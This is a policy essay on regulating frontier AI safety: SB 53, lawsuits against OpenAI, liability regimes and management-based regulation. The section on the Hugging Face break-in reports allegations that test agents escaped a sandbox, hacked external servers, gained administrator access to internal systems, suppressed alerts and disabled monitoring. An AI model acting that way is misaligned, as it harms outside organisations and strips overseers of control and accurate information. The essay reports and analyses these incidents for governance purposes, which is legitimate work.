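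The original frameworks also came partly from outside the companies. METR, then part of a non-profit research group, developed the concept of a responsible scaling policy and helped to promote it. The British government asked developers to publish their safety policies before its summit in November 2023. Because companies and governments influenced each other from the beginning, it is hard to say who adopted whose practice.

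The similarity between the law and the frameworks doesn't prove that companies wrote the law to suit themselves. Legislators may have copied the frameworks because they seemed sensible, or because a bill with familiar requirements had a better chance of becoming law after the veto of SB 1047. The strongest evidence of company influence is that legislators dropped the audits, but cost and a shortage of qualified auditors could also explain that decision.

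### Why regulators needed the companies

The best defence of this process is that in 2023 few people outside the leading developers had tested whether a model could help someone make a weapon, and the developers themselves were still arguing about how to do it. If a legislature had written its own tests then, the next generation of models would probably have made them useless. Ziosi et al. rely partly on this argument.

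Some evidence suggests that laws like this can reduce harm even when they leave the content to companies. In *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?* (2007), the economist Lori Bennear studied manufacturing plants in American states that required them to plan how to reduce toxic chemicals but generally didn't require them to carry out the plans. These plants cut their releases more than plants in other states did. The difference lasted only about six years, possibly because managers found the cheap improvements first and then treated the planning as paperwork.

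Bennear could measure the result because the plants had to report their toxic releases every year using the same definitions. Frontier developers choose many of their own measures. If a company publishes a new kind of test each year, no one, including the state, can easily tell whether its models are becoming safer. California could keep drawing on the companies' expertise and still ask them to report the same few measures every year, such as how often a safety team recommended a delay and what management then did.

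The group of people with the necessary expertise is also small. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar helped lead the 2025 California report and contributed to Carnegie's report on putting SB 53 into practice, and has since moved to Anthropic. Dean Ball, who advised on the Carnegie report, is now at OpenAI. Michael Chen, another contributor, has joined the California Office of Emergency Services, which receives developers' reports. Marta Ziosi was also one of the vice-chairs who drafted the European code.

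These moves don't show that anyone's advice was biased, and Chen's move gives the state someone who understands what the companies send it. But developers can usually pay much more than a state agency. Like the FAA, California will need enough specialists of its own, in this case to tell a developer when its framework is inadequate.

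## Lawsuits over AI harm and the developer's own safety records

SB 53 lets California read what a developer chooses to write about its safety work. But in a lawsuit, each side can make the other hand over relevant documents before trial, so a developer may have to produce emails, test results and warnings that it had kept to itself. On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, and much of the state's case concerns how OpenAI ran its safety work.

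### The break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing experimental models in a sandbox, a closed computing environment that should have kept them off the internet. Its agents got out and entered Hugging Face's servers using stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw, according to Boone (2026) in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. The California Attorney General says hundreds of agents acted together in an attack that lasted about two and a half days. OpenAI has said it learned of the attack only days later, when Hugging Face told it.

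The state alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped and were misusing other organisations' computers. It also alleges that OpenAI deliberately removes safeguards from models during training and experiments, and that agents gained administrator-level access to some of OpenAI's own critical systems. The state says OpenAI admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, though that total doesn't show how many of the incidents were serious.

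### The claims and the possible penalties

California's Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair and deceptive business practices. Bonta argues that OpenAI broke it by testing dangerous models without enough protection and by misleading people about that protection. He also argues that OpenAI is a public nuisance, meaning something that harms or endangers many people, such as a factory that pollutes a town's river. In 2017 a California appeal court largely upheld a nuisance judgment against three paint makers that had promoted lead paint for homes while knowing it was dangerous. An AI developer's risk reports could similarly help prove that it knew its models were dangerous.

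Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from those he considers risky. The state also wants OpenAI to repay money that people and organisations lost, and seeks $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*).

The size of the penalty depends on how the court counts violations. If it counted one violation for each of 80 incidents, the two defendants would together owe $400,000. But California courts have sometimes counted one for each person who received a misleading statement. A million recipients would raise the maximum to $2.5 billion per defendant, so a misleading sentence about safety could cost OpenAI more than the break-in itself.

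A court order could affect OpenAI's internal organisation more than either penalty would. For instance, a judge could require continuous monitoring of tests or an outside assessor, much as the FTC's 2019 order required for Facebook's privacy work.

OpenAI responded that the suit appears to single it out for a problem every major developer has identified. It said it had published a technical report, commissioned and published an independent one, notified the affected organisations and strengthened safeguards across its research systems. It also said it would keep working with Bonta's office. No court has yet tested California's allegations.

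### Safety work as evidence

The state alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies and kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards were too weak. An internal policy helps a plaintiff because it shows what the company itself considered careful. Many American courts let juries consider such policies in negligence cases but don't treat them as the legal standard, partly because doing so would punish companies for setting themselves high standards.

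The allegations about monitoring are awkward for OpenAI to defend against. If staff knew that agents had escaped, they should have stopped the tests, and if they didn't know, the company wasn't watching closely enough. OpenAI said it heard about the attack from the victim, which helps it against the first charge but supports the second.

Bonta blames an internal culture that put growth and fast development ahead of safety. This may be the hardest allegation to prove, since nearly every company wants to grow. Good evidence would be a budget request that managers refused or a warning they overrode to meet a release date. OpenAI could point to Zico Kolter's testimony that nobody at the company resisted when its safety committee asked for delays.

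The state also uses OpenAI's public statements in its case, including some of the company's most candid publications. OpenAI had assured people that it tested models under strict control, which the state considers misleading. It had also warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, which suggests that it could foresee one. Bonta cites OpenAI's October report that its agents had suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring, and its later finding that more capable models are harder to supervise.

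Disclosing less also carries risks. California Attorney General Bonta announced a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena at the end of September, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The state alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. The state now cites those responses as a reason to believe that the full extent of the problem is unknown.

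Outsiders can use a company's promises in the same way. In September the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had committed to, including one on loss of control. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that the group thinks this may have broken SB 53.

OpenAI's point that every major developer has the same problem may not help it much. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports testimony to Congress that many developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test, or restrain the models through written instructions. OpenAI's methods may therefore have been fairly normal, but American courts don't always accept common practice as reasonable care. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites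 a 1932 case in which the court found a tugboat owner careless for not having a working radio receiver. Most tugs lacked one, but a radio cost very little compared with the cargo it could have saved.

If every developer has identified a problem, that problem is foreseeable. In 2024 van der Merwe and colleagues described a hypothetical case in which a model created a computer worm that escaped a developer's test environment and damaged machines around the world. They thought the developer might well be liable for failing to contain it.

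### What a written warning costs

The following example uses invented numbers. A developer's safety staff want to rebuild a test environment for $10 million. The rebuild would cut the chance of an escape that does $500 million of damage from 4 percent to 1 percent. After an escape, a court has a 20 percent chance of finding the developer negligent if nobody had warned managers in writing, and an 80 percent chance if managers had received a written warning and done nothing. The court would accept the rebuild as reasonable care.

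| Expected cost to the developer | No warning, no rebuild | Written warning, no rebuild | Written warning, rebuild |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | $4m | $16m | $10m |
| Strict liability | $20m | $20m | $15m |

Under negligence, a manager who receives the warning should pay $10 million for the rebuild, because that is less than the $16 million at stake. This is the result the public wants, but the manager would be even better off if nobody had written the warning. A developer can save money by not investigating risks, just as a company can pay less in fines by not looking for crime.

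Such a company might tell its researchers to raise problems by phone, or have lawyers commission sensitive reviews so it can claim they are confidential legal advice. It would hire people who know the industry's standards and can show that the company met them. It would have less use for a researcher who keeps finding dangers the standards don't cover.

A court can correct this by asking what a competent safety team would have found. If the lack of a warning itself looked careless and raised the chance of liability to 60 percent, silence would cost the developer $12 million on average, so the rebuild would again be cheaper. SB 53's anonymous reporting channel also makes silence harder.

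Kierans and colleagues are more optimistic about record-keeping. They argue that thorough safety documentation reduces liability for responsible developers, and that voluntary standards, such as the US government's risk management framework for AI, already have some legal force in negligence cases. This is right for a company that acts on its warnings, but in the example, keeping a good record without acting on it is expensive.

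Under strict liability, a written warning about a weak sandbox doesn't change the compensation the developer owes, so its managers benefit from finding and fixing the weakness. They would want engineers who can prevent escapes and would have less need for staff who document that the company was careful. But they might still worry about written warnings, because a jury can add punitive damages if managers knowingly ignored a danger.

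A safe harbour protects a company from certain claims if it meets set conditions. If a certificate protected the developer in the example from all damages, the developer could record the warning without fear, but it would rebuild the test environment only if the certificate required it. It would hire people who understood the certifier's checklist.

Lawmakers could instead protect the records and leave liability unchanged. Many American states keep the discussions of hospital committees that review doctors' mistakes out of malpractice suits, so that doctors will speak frankly. A similar rule for AI safety reviews could encourage candour, but it might deprive people harmed by the developer of their best evidence. A narrower protection already exists in negligence cases, where a plaintiff generally can't use a repair made after an accident to prove that the company was careless before it. Courts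 often don't extend that protection to the investigation that led to the repair, so it may not cover the reports OpenAI published after the break-in.

### Weil's case for strict liability

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, wants courts to treat frontier AI development like blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger. He argues in *Your AI Breaks It?* that negligence law is too narrow. After a car accident, a court asks whether the driver was speeding or drunk, not whether the trip was worth the risk of driving such a large vehicle. Similarly, a court would ask whether a developer ran the usual tests before releasing a model, when the mistake may have been releasing it at all. Since nobody yet knows how to make these systems reliably safe, a developer could follow every best practice and still cause a disaster.

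Ordinary damages can't deter a disaster that would bankrupt the company, so Weil proposes adding punitive damages for near misses. If an AI system causes a small harm in a way that suggests it could have caused a catastrophe, the developer would also pay for that larger risk. The Hugging Face break-in seems a fairly good example.

The method works only if near misses are much more common than catastrophes. Suppose a developer could pay at most $10 billion in any one case. With 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, punitive damages could in principle make developers account for a catastrophe costing $10 trillion. With only ten, the limit would be $100 billion. If near misses turned out to be rare, Weil would consider requiring government approval of models instead.

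Courts may not apply strict liability to AI developers. They rarely add to the list of abnormally dangerous activities that carry it, and van der Merwe and colleagues point out that courts usually don't apply it to a dangerous object once its maker has sold it. The case for strict liability is stronger when a model escapes during testing, because the developer has not yet sold or released it. The US Supreme Court also limited punitive damages in 2003, when it said that they should rarely reach ten times the compensation, although judges may consider harm that could have happened. To do that, a court would have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe, on which experts disagree widely. Weil accepts that researchers still need to develop ways to make that estimate.

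Another objection is that strict liability would slow a useful technology. Weil replies that if AI's benefits exceed its harms, developers can pay for the harms and pass the cost on to customers. But strict liability would charge a developer for all the foreseeable harm, even though the developer doesn't receive all the benefits. If an AI system helps find a cheap cure for a disease, for example, most of the gain goes to patients who never paid the developer. Developers might therefore hold back some products that are worth having.

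Weil acknowledges other limits. A developer might move to a country with weaker laws, and governments that build AI would worry less about damages than companies do. Safety research also helps a developer's rivals, so even a company that had to pay for all its accidents would probably spend too little on it. So strict liability might lead a developer to hire more people to secure its own systems without giving it enough reason to fund a team like OpenAI's former Superalignment group.

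### Ball's proposal to trade certification for protection

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposed a safe harbour for AI developers. The government would authorise several private bodies to certify developers, who could choose whether to join. If a developer met a body's heightened standard of care, injured people couldn't bring tort claims against it over customers' misuse of its models.

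Ball thinks a single government regulator would adapt too slowly, while competing private bodies could try different methods. These bodies would examine the whole company, including its research practices and internal processes, because developers now change their models so often that a certificate for one model would soon be out of date. A certifier could therefore ask whether the safety team has enough staff and whether managers listen to it, which a test of the finished model can't reveal.

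The protection would help a developer whose customer used a model to run a scam, but it wouldn't have helped OpenAI with the break-in, because no customer was misusing the agents. Ball also leaves consumer protection law out of the bargain, so a certified developer could still be sued for misleading the public about safety.

The main difficulty is that certifiers would compete for developers' business. A developer that disliked one certifier's questions could look for a more lenient certifier, much as a military contractor can choose its own cybersecurity assessor. Ball anticipates this and proposes both safeguards against a race to the bottom and government oversight of certifiers. Those safeguards depend on officials noticing that a certifier has become too lenient, possibly before any accident exposes it.

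A victim of misuse would also lose the chance to show that a certified developer had been careless. Courts normally treat compliance with regulations as necessary but not sufficient for avoiding liability. Van der Merwe and colleagues think legislatures may change that but should do so carefully, because lawsuits can encourage developers to do more than the rules require. Weil's criticism of best practices also applies to certificates, since a certifier can't require a safety technique that nobody has invented.

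### Other suits over internal safeguards

At least eight other states were already suing OpenAI when California did, mainly over harm to ChatGPT's users. Florida filed first, in June 2026, and also sued Sam Altman personally. The Florida Attorney General's Office's *Complaint* (2026) uses OpenAI's internal safety work unusually directly. In its gross negligence claim, the state alleges that OpenAI ignored precautions its own scientists had urged, and that Altman personally pushed out the GPT-4o version of ChatGPT without enough safety review.

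Florida also claims that ChatGPT has a defective design. In such cases a plaintiff usually describes a safer design, such as a saw with a guard. Florida argues that OpenAI could have reduced the harm by listening to its scientists and "by not dissolving research teams dedicated to ensuring ChatGPT's safety". If a court accepted this argument, closing a safety team could count as a design choice, and developers would have a financial reason to keep such teams. Florida would probably still have to show what the teams would have changed in ChatGPT and that those changes would have prevented the injuries.

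Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI was in federal court for part of the year, until a judge sent it back to state court in September, according to *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court* (Dickerson, 2026). On 28 September, Florida asked for a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI developing new models without independent safety guardrails. The state's attorney general, James Uthmeier, argues that the company can't properly regulate its own technology, according to *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* (Walker and Lotz, 2026).

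The motion cites the Hugging Face break-in and Altman's support for slowing AI development. *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) quotes the state's lawyers as writing that the defendants "have asked the government to tie them to the mast". OpenAI could reasonably answer that supporting a slowdown that binds every developer doesn't mean agreeing to stop alone. A judge who granted the request would also have to decide what makes a guardrail independent, with less technical help than a regulator would have.

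Four advocacy groups brought a broader case in November. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) names Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX as well as OpenAI. It relies on the same law as Bonta's first claim and seeks a court order rather than damages. Unlike the attorney general, private plaintiffs under this law must first show that they lost money or property, which may be difficult for groups worried mainly about future accidents.

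In Scientific American's *Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, a private plaintiff in Hawaii describes asking a court to pause OpenAI's products in the state until the company meets several conditions, including restoring its promise to devote 20 percent of its resources to alignment and safety research. A judge could check the spending fairly easily, but the company could meet the target by relabelling existing work as safety research.

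### Pressure from insurers and courts

Insurers can influence a company's safety work before any accident by charging a badly run company more or refusing to cover it. Kierans and colleagues describe research by Decker and Rauhut on nuclear security, which found that insurers, credit rating agencies and courts increasingly look at how operators govern risk as well as whether they meet the minimum rules. Judges, lawyers and insurers told the researchers that good records of how an operator governs risk could reduce its liability and make insurance easier to get. These are professional opinions rather than measurements of premiums or verdicts, but they are consistent with the link between INPO's grades and nuclear operators' premiums.

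American nuclear law also caps what operators can owe after an accident. Weil thinks this is a poor model for AI because a cap weakens the operator's reason to prevent the largest disasters, even though it helps ensure that victims receive some money. To replace that incentive, an AI insurer would have to charge more for dangerous practices, but it would have few past accidents on which to base the price.

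OpenAI made the changes it cites in its defence before California sued, so the suit itself didn't cause them. Bonta's investigation may have contributed, but OpenAI also had to reassure its customers and stop its agents from attacking anyone else.

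## Can a regulator be neutral about the structures it requires?

A California judge who ordered OpenAI to bring in an outside assessor would be deciding part of the company's structure. Regulators do the same whenever they write rules about officers or committees, and many would rather not. They may aim instead for regulatory neutrality, which means not favouring one internal structure over another.

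A regulator can try to be neutral about design, credit or burden. It is neutral about design if it tells a company which risk to control and lets the company decide how to organise the work. It is neutral about credit if it gives a company no leniency just for having a committee or a policy. It is neutral about burden if its rules give no advantage to companies that already have the structure.

A regulator can be neutral in one way and not in another. SB 53 is fairly neutral about design because developers describe their own governance, whereas the White House accord prescribes layers. The bank mandate was not neutral about design, because it prescribed a risk committee, or about burden, because many large banks already had one.

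### Where companies know more than officials

Companies differ from one another and usually know more about their own risks than officials do. In *Management-Based Regulation* (2003), Coglianese and Lazer use these facts to work out when a regulator should let companies design their own controls. A regulator of fruit juice, for example, could specify how hot the juice must get or limit the bacteria in the finished bottle. It could also require each company to identify where contamination might get in and decide how to stop it.

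| | Results easy to measure | Results hard to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Companies similar, technology stable | Limit the results or specify the technology | Specify the technology |
| Companies varied or technology changing | Limit the results | Require planning |

Management-based regulation therefore makes most sense when officials can neither measure results cheaply nor find one technology that suits every site. Chemical accidents, for example, are too rare for officials to judge a plant by how many it had last year. The sites under the federal workplace safety agency's planning rule also varied too much for one technology, as there were more than 25,000 of them, from drug factories to public sewage works.

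Frontier AI seems to fit too, because the technology changes quickly and nobody can reliably measure a model's chance of causing a catastrophe. But a regulator could get to know half a dozen large developers quite well, which no agency could do with 25,000 chemical sites.

A required structure can also stay in place after it stops being useful. Coglianese and Lazer point out that companies required to install a particular technology have less reason to look for a better one, and the same could be true of companies required to organise themselves in a particular way. If a law had required every developer to keep a central team for catastrophic risks, OpenAI could not have divided its team's work among other teams, as it reportedly did in 2026. Nobody yet knows whether that change was a mistake, and such a law would have made it harder to find out.

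Griffith (2016), in *Corporate Governance in an Era of Compliance*, objects on different grounds. Boards and state corporate law are supposed to determine how a company governs itself, but Griffith argues that enforcement officials have imposed the compliance department from outside, without clear authority and with little evidence that the structures work. *Negotiated Corporate Criminal Settlements* supports the point about authority. American prosecutors can use settlements to require reforms that go beyond any duty set by a legislature or regulator. The bank mandate supports the point about evidence, since researchers found no sign that the committees created under it reduced risk.

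In a later paper, Griffith concludes that the government should stay out of "the organizational details of compliance" and limit itself to making and enforcing the law.

### Planning that companies would rather avoid

A regulator still has much to enforce when companies write their own plans. Coglianese and Lazer show why with the example of a company that sees a 10 percent chance that studying its processes will reveal a change that saves it $1 million. The study is worth $100,000 on average, so the company will pay for it if it costs less than that.

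If there is also a 10 percent chance that the study leads the regulator to make the company spend $2 million on something that helps only the public, the expected gain of $100,000 becomes an expected loss of $100,000, and the company would rather not do the study. Arlen and Kraakman found the same problem with monitoring, which can cost a company more in fines than it saves.

How much the regulator has to enforce depends on what the company would do if left alone.

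| Does planning pay for the company? | Does carrying out the plan pay? | What the regulator has to enforce |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Nothing |
| No | Yes | Planning |
| Yes | No | Carrying out the plan, with enough access to see that the planning was honest |
| No | No | Both |

Coglianese and Lazer think the case in the last row is probably the most common. A meat company, for example, has some reason to keep its products clean, but investigators find it hard to trace an illness to one plant, so the company bears only part of the cost of a mistake.

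### Power under the existing law

Griffith's remedy assumes that a government can leave a company's structure alone by writing no rules about it. The legal economist Robert Hale (1923) attacked a similar assumption in *Coercion and Distribution in a Supposedly Non-Coercive State*, his review of a book by the economist Thomas Nixon Carver. Carver wanted the state to prevent violence and fraud, enforce contracts and mostly let the economy run itself.

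Hale replied that protecting property is itself a use of state power. A worker with no money can't legally eat other people's food, grow food on their land or use their machines, and so has to accept some employer's terms. In Hale's view, transferring control of a factory from its owner to officials or an elected union would only move the power to "a different set of persons", without increasing or reducing the constraint that the government enforces.

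Hale's argument was about wages and property, but it also applies to safety units. Suppose an engineer refuses to approve a release and the developer dismisses her. With no statute protecting her, the developer can cancel her pass and call the police if she won't leave. Management already has the power to make the final decision, and the state backs it. A statute protecting her job would move some of that power to her.

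Similarly, negligence and strict liability reward different kinds of safety staff, so a legislature influences whom developers hire even when it leaves the existing liability rule in place.

So a regulator can't avoid affecting a company's structure, but some rules intrude more than others. Officials need to know much less about AI to protect an engineer from dismissal than to design her department. Hale also insisted that calling an arrangement coercive doesn't condemn it, and he thought it depended on the facts whether a legal restriction left people with more real freedom. Someone who accepts all this can still share Griffith's doubts about prosecutors deciding how companies are organised.

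### What inspectors can see

A regulator that lets companies design their own compliance structures still has to decide whether each company has complied. Edelman's work suggests that officials who can't observe what they care about will rely on the structures they can see, as judges did when they deferred to grievance procedures. American food inspection shows how hard such reliance is to avoid.

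In 1996 the Agriculture Department began requiring meat and poultry companies to identify the points where contamination could occur, set a limit for each one and record whether they stayed within it. Companies wrote their own plans and didn't need to have them approved in advance. The department had inspectors in every plant, but their traditional job was to look at and smell carcasses. Coglianese and Lazer report that the inspectors could check whether a company was following its plan but not whether the plan was any good. Officials in the two largest inspection offices said they might need five more years to review all the plans.

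The department examined 47 plants in depth in 2000 and 2001 and found significant violations at 44 of them. At 42 plants, the company had not fully analysed its hazards. The 47 were less than 1 percent of all plants, so they may not have been typical.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates seafood, had fewer inspectors and could visit fish processors only once a year. On about half of those visits, the product line it had chosen to inspect wasn't running, so the inspector could only read the paperwork.

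Yet meat seems to have become safer. Salmonella became about 10 to 60 percent less common, depending on the product, after the new rule took effect. This only compares the periods before and after, so other changes may have caused part of the fall. The department could make this comparison only because it tested the meat as well as reading the plans.

Without such tests, a regulator has difficulty judging a company's management. Officials use management-based regulation where results are hard to measure and companies vary, and Coglianese and Lazer accept that these conditions also make good management hard to recognise.

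Regulators often respond by publishing a model that companies don't have to follow. The FDA's guidance on fish let a company use other measures if it could establish scientifically that they were adequate. A cautious company will probably copy the guidance, because that is cheaper than defending its own measures. The European code of practice gives its signatories a similar incentive to use its standard arrangement. Most companies may therefore end up with the same design, even though the regulator is formally neutral.

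### When a mandate is justified

Jennifer Arlen and Marcel Kahan take a position between Griffith's and the prosecutors'. In *Prosecutors in the Boardroom* (2016), they write that prosecutors now regularly make large companies change their internal governance as well as pay a fine. In *Corporate Governance Regulation through Nonprosecution* (2017), they argue that prosecutors should do this much more selectively. They would allow a mandate only if managers failed to prevent or report wrongdoing because they personally gained from the wrongdoing or from weak controls. The mandate would also have to be designed to fix that problem.

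A corporate fine falls on the company and so on its shareholders. Suppose a control that costs $1 million would save a company $5 million in expected fines but cost its head of sales a $300,000 bonus. The shareholders would want the control, but the head of sales would not. A bigger fine might not change his mind if he expected to leave before anyone discovered the offence. Making the company hire more compliance staff wouldn't help much either if they reported to him, but letting them report to independent directors might.

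If managers have no such conflict, the prospect of a lower fine for reporting and cooperating already gives them a reason to find a good structure. Requiring the prosecutor's design would then add cost and perhaps replace a better one.

The 2019 order against Facebook comes close to meeting the condition about design, because it took away Mark Zuckerberg's power to remove the privacy compliance officers. The bank mandate would fail the condition about managers, because it applied to every large bank whether or not its executives gained from weak controls.

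Arlen and Kahan were writing about settlements with individual companies, so a legislature would have to adapt their conditions. It could ask whether managers throughout an industry have a personal reason to neglect safety. Managers at an AI developer may well have one if an early release would raise the value of their shares. SB 53 addresses a conflict of this kind by requiring developers to share whistleblowers' reports with their directors and officers, except anyone accused in them.

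Christine Parker's *The Open Corporation* (2002) proposes that regulators give up the appearance of neutrality and judge companies' self-regulation openly. Under this approach, which Parker calls meta-regulation, companies would evaluate their own systems and report the results, and regulators would assess and learn from those evaluations. Coglianese and Nash, in *Using Public Law to Shape Private Organizations*, similarly describe a government that directs organisations to regulate themselves but keeps the power to decide whether they do so adequately.

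Regulators' judgements are easier to challenge when they are made openly. If California's officials quietly accepted vague frameworks, developers' lawyers would learn what was good enough, and nobody else could challenge the standard. If officials published their reasons for accepting or rejecting a framework, safety researchers and rival developers could dispute them. But companies would also copy whatever had passed, so Parker's proposal would not end the drift towards a single design. The proposal also depends on regulators having staff who can tell a good system from a bad one, which the meat inspectors mostly could not do.

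### Plans to use fewer toxic chemicals

Some governments have required companies to make a plan but left most of its content to them, so researchers can check what such rules achieved. Bennear studied one example, the rules on toxic chemicals that fourteen American states adopted in the 1990s. Those states also made plants publicly file progress reports. The study covered just over 31,000 plants and accounted for differences between them, other regulations and how much residents cared about the environment.

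Plants under the planning rules reduced their releases by 30 percent more than other plants, according to Stavins and Miller's *Regulating Pollution Through Information Disclosure*, the final report of the wider research project. Coglianese and Nash's *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance* puts the difference at nearly 60,000 pounds of chemicals per plant. The regulated plants were also more likely to change their processes to reduce the toxic waste they produced, but the effect on releases was temporary.

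Massachusetts was one of the states with such a rule, and its checks were light. A state-authorised planner had to certify that each plan met the official criteria, which required a "good faith and reasonable effort" to find ways of using fewer toxic chemicals. The company didn't have to carry out the plan, and the public couldn't read it. Even so, about 80 percent of the facilities in one survey said they had carried out at least some of the projects they identified. This suggests that many belonged in the second row of the enforcement table, where planning doesn't look worthwhile in advance but produces some worthwhile results.

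The yearly federal reports Bennear relied on are imperfect because plants produced the figures themselves and had to report a chemical only if they used more than a set amount.

Stavins and Miller give the example of a plant that reports releasing 500 pounds each of two chemicals. The next year it releases 495 pounds of one, and its use of the other drops below the reporting threshold. Its reported total falls from 1,000 pounds to 495, although it may have released as much as 995. They estimate that such gaps could explain up to 40 percent of the fall in reported releases in Massachusetts.

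This matters less for Bennear's comparison than for the raw totals, because plants in the other states faced the same federal thresholds. The comparison would still exaggerate the effect of planning if planning led more plants to cut their use to just below the threshold. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, another study of these plans, warns that closer monitoring can make reported releases rise or fall, depending on whether regulators can verify the reports.

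Other research on management requirements and voluntary programmes has found smaller effects. Coglianese and Nash describe a survey of 3,200 manufacturing facilities, some of which had adopted an environmental management system because a customer insisted on it. Managers at those facilities reported more progress on energy use, recycling and spills than managers at facilities without a system, but no more progress in other areas. Metal finishing companies that joined a voluntary federal programme in 1998 had made many of their improvements before the programme began.

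The results may be mixed because managers' attitudes matter more than their systems. Coglianese and Nash report that researchers have not been able to separate the effects of the two. If attitudes matter most, requiring a structure will do little at the companies that most need to improve.

### Injury prevention in California

Since 1991 California has required employers to have an injury and illness prevention programme. According to EHS Today's *Adequate Enforcement of Cal-OSHA’s I2P2 Can Reduce Injuries*, employers must tell employees about risks, survey the workplace regularly, fix the hazards they find, train workers and investigate injuries. They have a good deal of freedom in how they organise this work.

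The research organisation RAND published the first evaluation of the rule in 2012, examining how injury rates changed after inspectors cited employers for different violations. At businesses cited for failures in training, dealing with hazards or investigating injuries, rates fell by at least 20 percent in the two years after the inspection, according to Safety+Health's *California's IIPP reduces injuries among cited employers*. Inspectors could also cite an employer simply for having no written programme, but RAND found a benefit only at businesses that had broken the more specific requirements, as ISHN's *What's so scary about I2P2?* (2012) reports. The average penalty for breaking the rule was $125, probably less than it costs to train one new worker properly.

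John Mendeloff, who led the study, called the safety effects "real, but not very large". He thought they were not larger mainly because inspectors often checked only the employer's written programme. An employer could satisfy these inspectors with a symbolic structure, such as a manual that nobody used.

The 20 percent fall may partly reflect chance. Inspectors often visit after an accident, when an employer's injury rate is unusually high and would probably drop anyway. Employers cited for paperwork violations were also inspected but saw no similar benefit, which suggests that chance isn't the whole explanation. But the two groups may have differed from the start, because an inspector who finds poor training may be investigating a worse accident than one who finds a missing document.

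### What neutrality costs

A regulator can still be neutral about some of the design. The states that regulated pollution and California left companies to work out most of the details, and both had some success. But a regulator should probably decide who can dismiss safety staff and whether those staff can speak to the directors, because managers otherwise control both and may benefit when the staff stay quiet. These are narrow choices, and officials can make them without knowing which technical controls work best.

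Neutrality about credit is more valuable, but it takes more work. An inspector can read a safety manual in an hour, but finding out whether workers received the training means interviewing them, and judging whether the training was any good takes an expert.

Measuring results doesn't always solve this, because one company's figures are usually too small to judge by, as with diversity programmes. If an employer with ten injuries a year achieved the 20 percent reduction that RAND found, it would expect eight injuries a year. But the number could easily fall to eight, or rise to twelve, by chance.

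For disasters that may never have happened before, a regulator has to look at conduct instead. It could pick ten warnings that a developer's safety staff raised in the past year and trace what managers did about each. It could also repeat a few of the developer's tests. If it lacks the resources for such checks, it would do better to give credit only for things it can verify, such as promptly reporting an incident, than to reward a committee it knows only from a document.

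Burden is the hardest thing for a regulator to be neutral about, because almost any requirement demands less of a company that already meets it. Small companies also often lack the staff for elaborate management systems. At a conference that Coglianese and Nash describe, one participant estimated that the paperwork for the federal rule on chemical accidents took nearly 100,000 hours of managers' time a year.

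Exempting small companies reduces their burden, but the regulator learns less. Once a Massachusetts plant's use of a chemical fell below the reporting threshold, officials could no longer tell from its reports how much it released. California applies most of SB 53 only to large developers, so it may similarly learn little about how a smaller company controls an equally dangerous model. A longer deadline or a simpler form would lower small developers' costs while still giving the state the information it needs.
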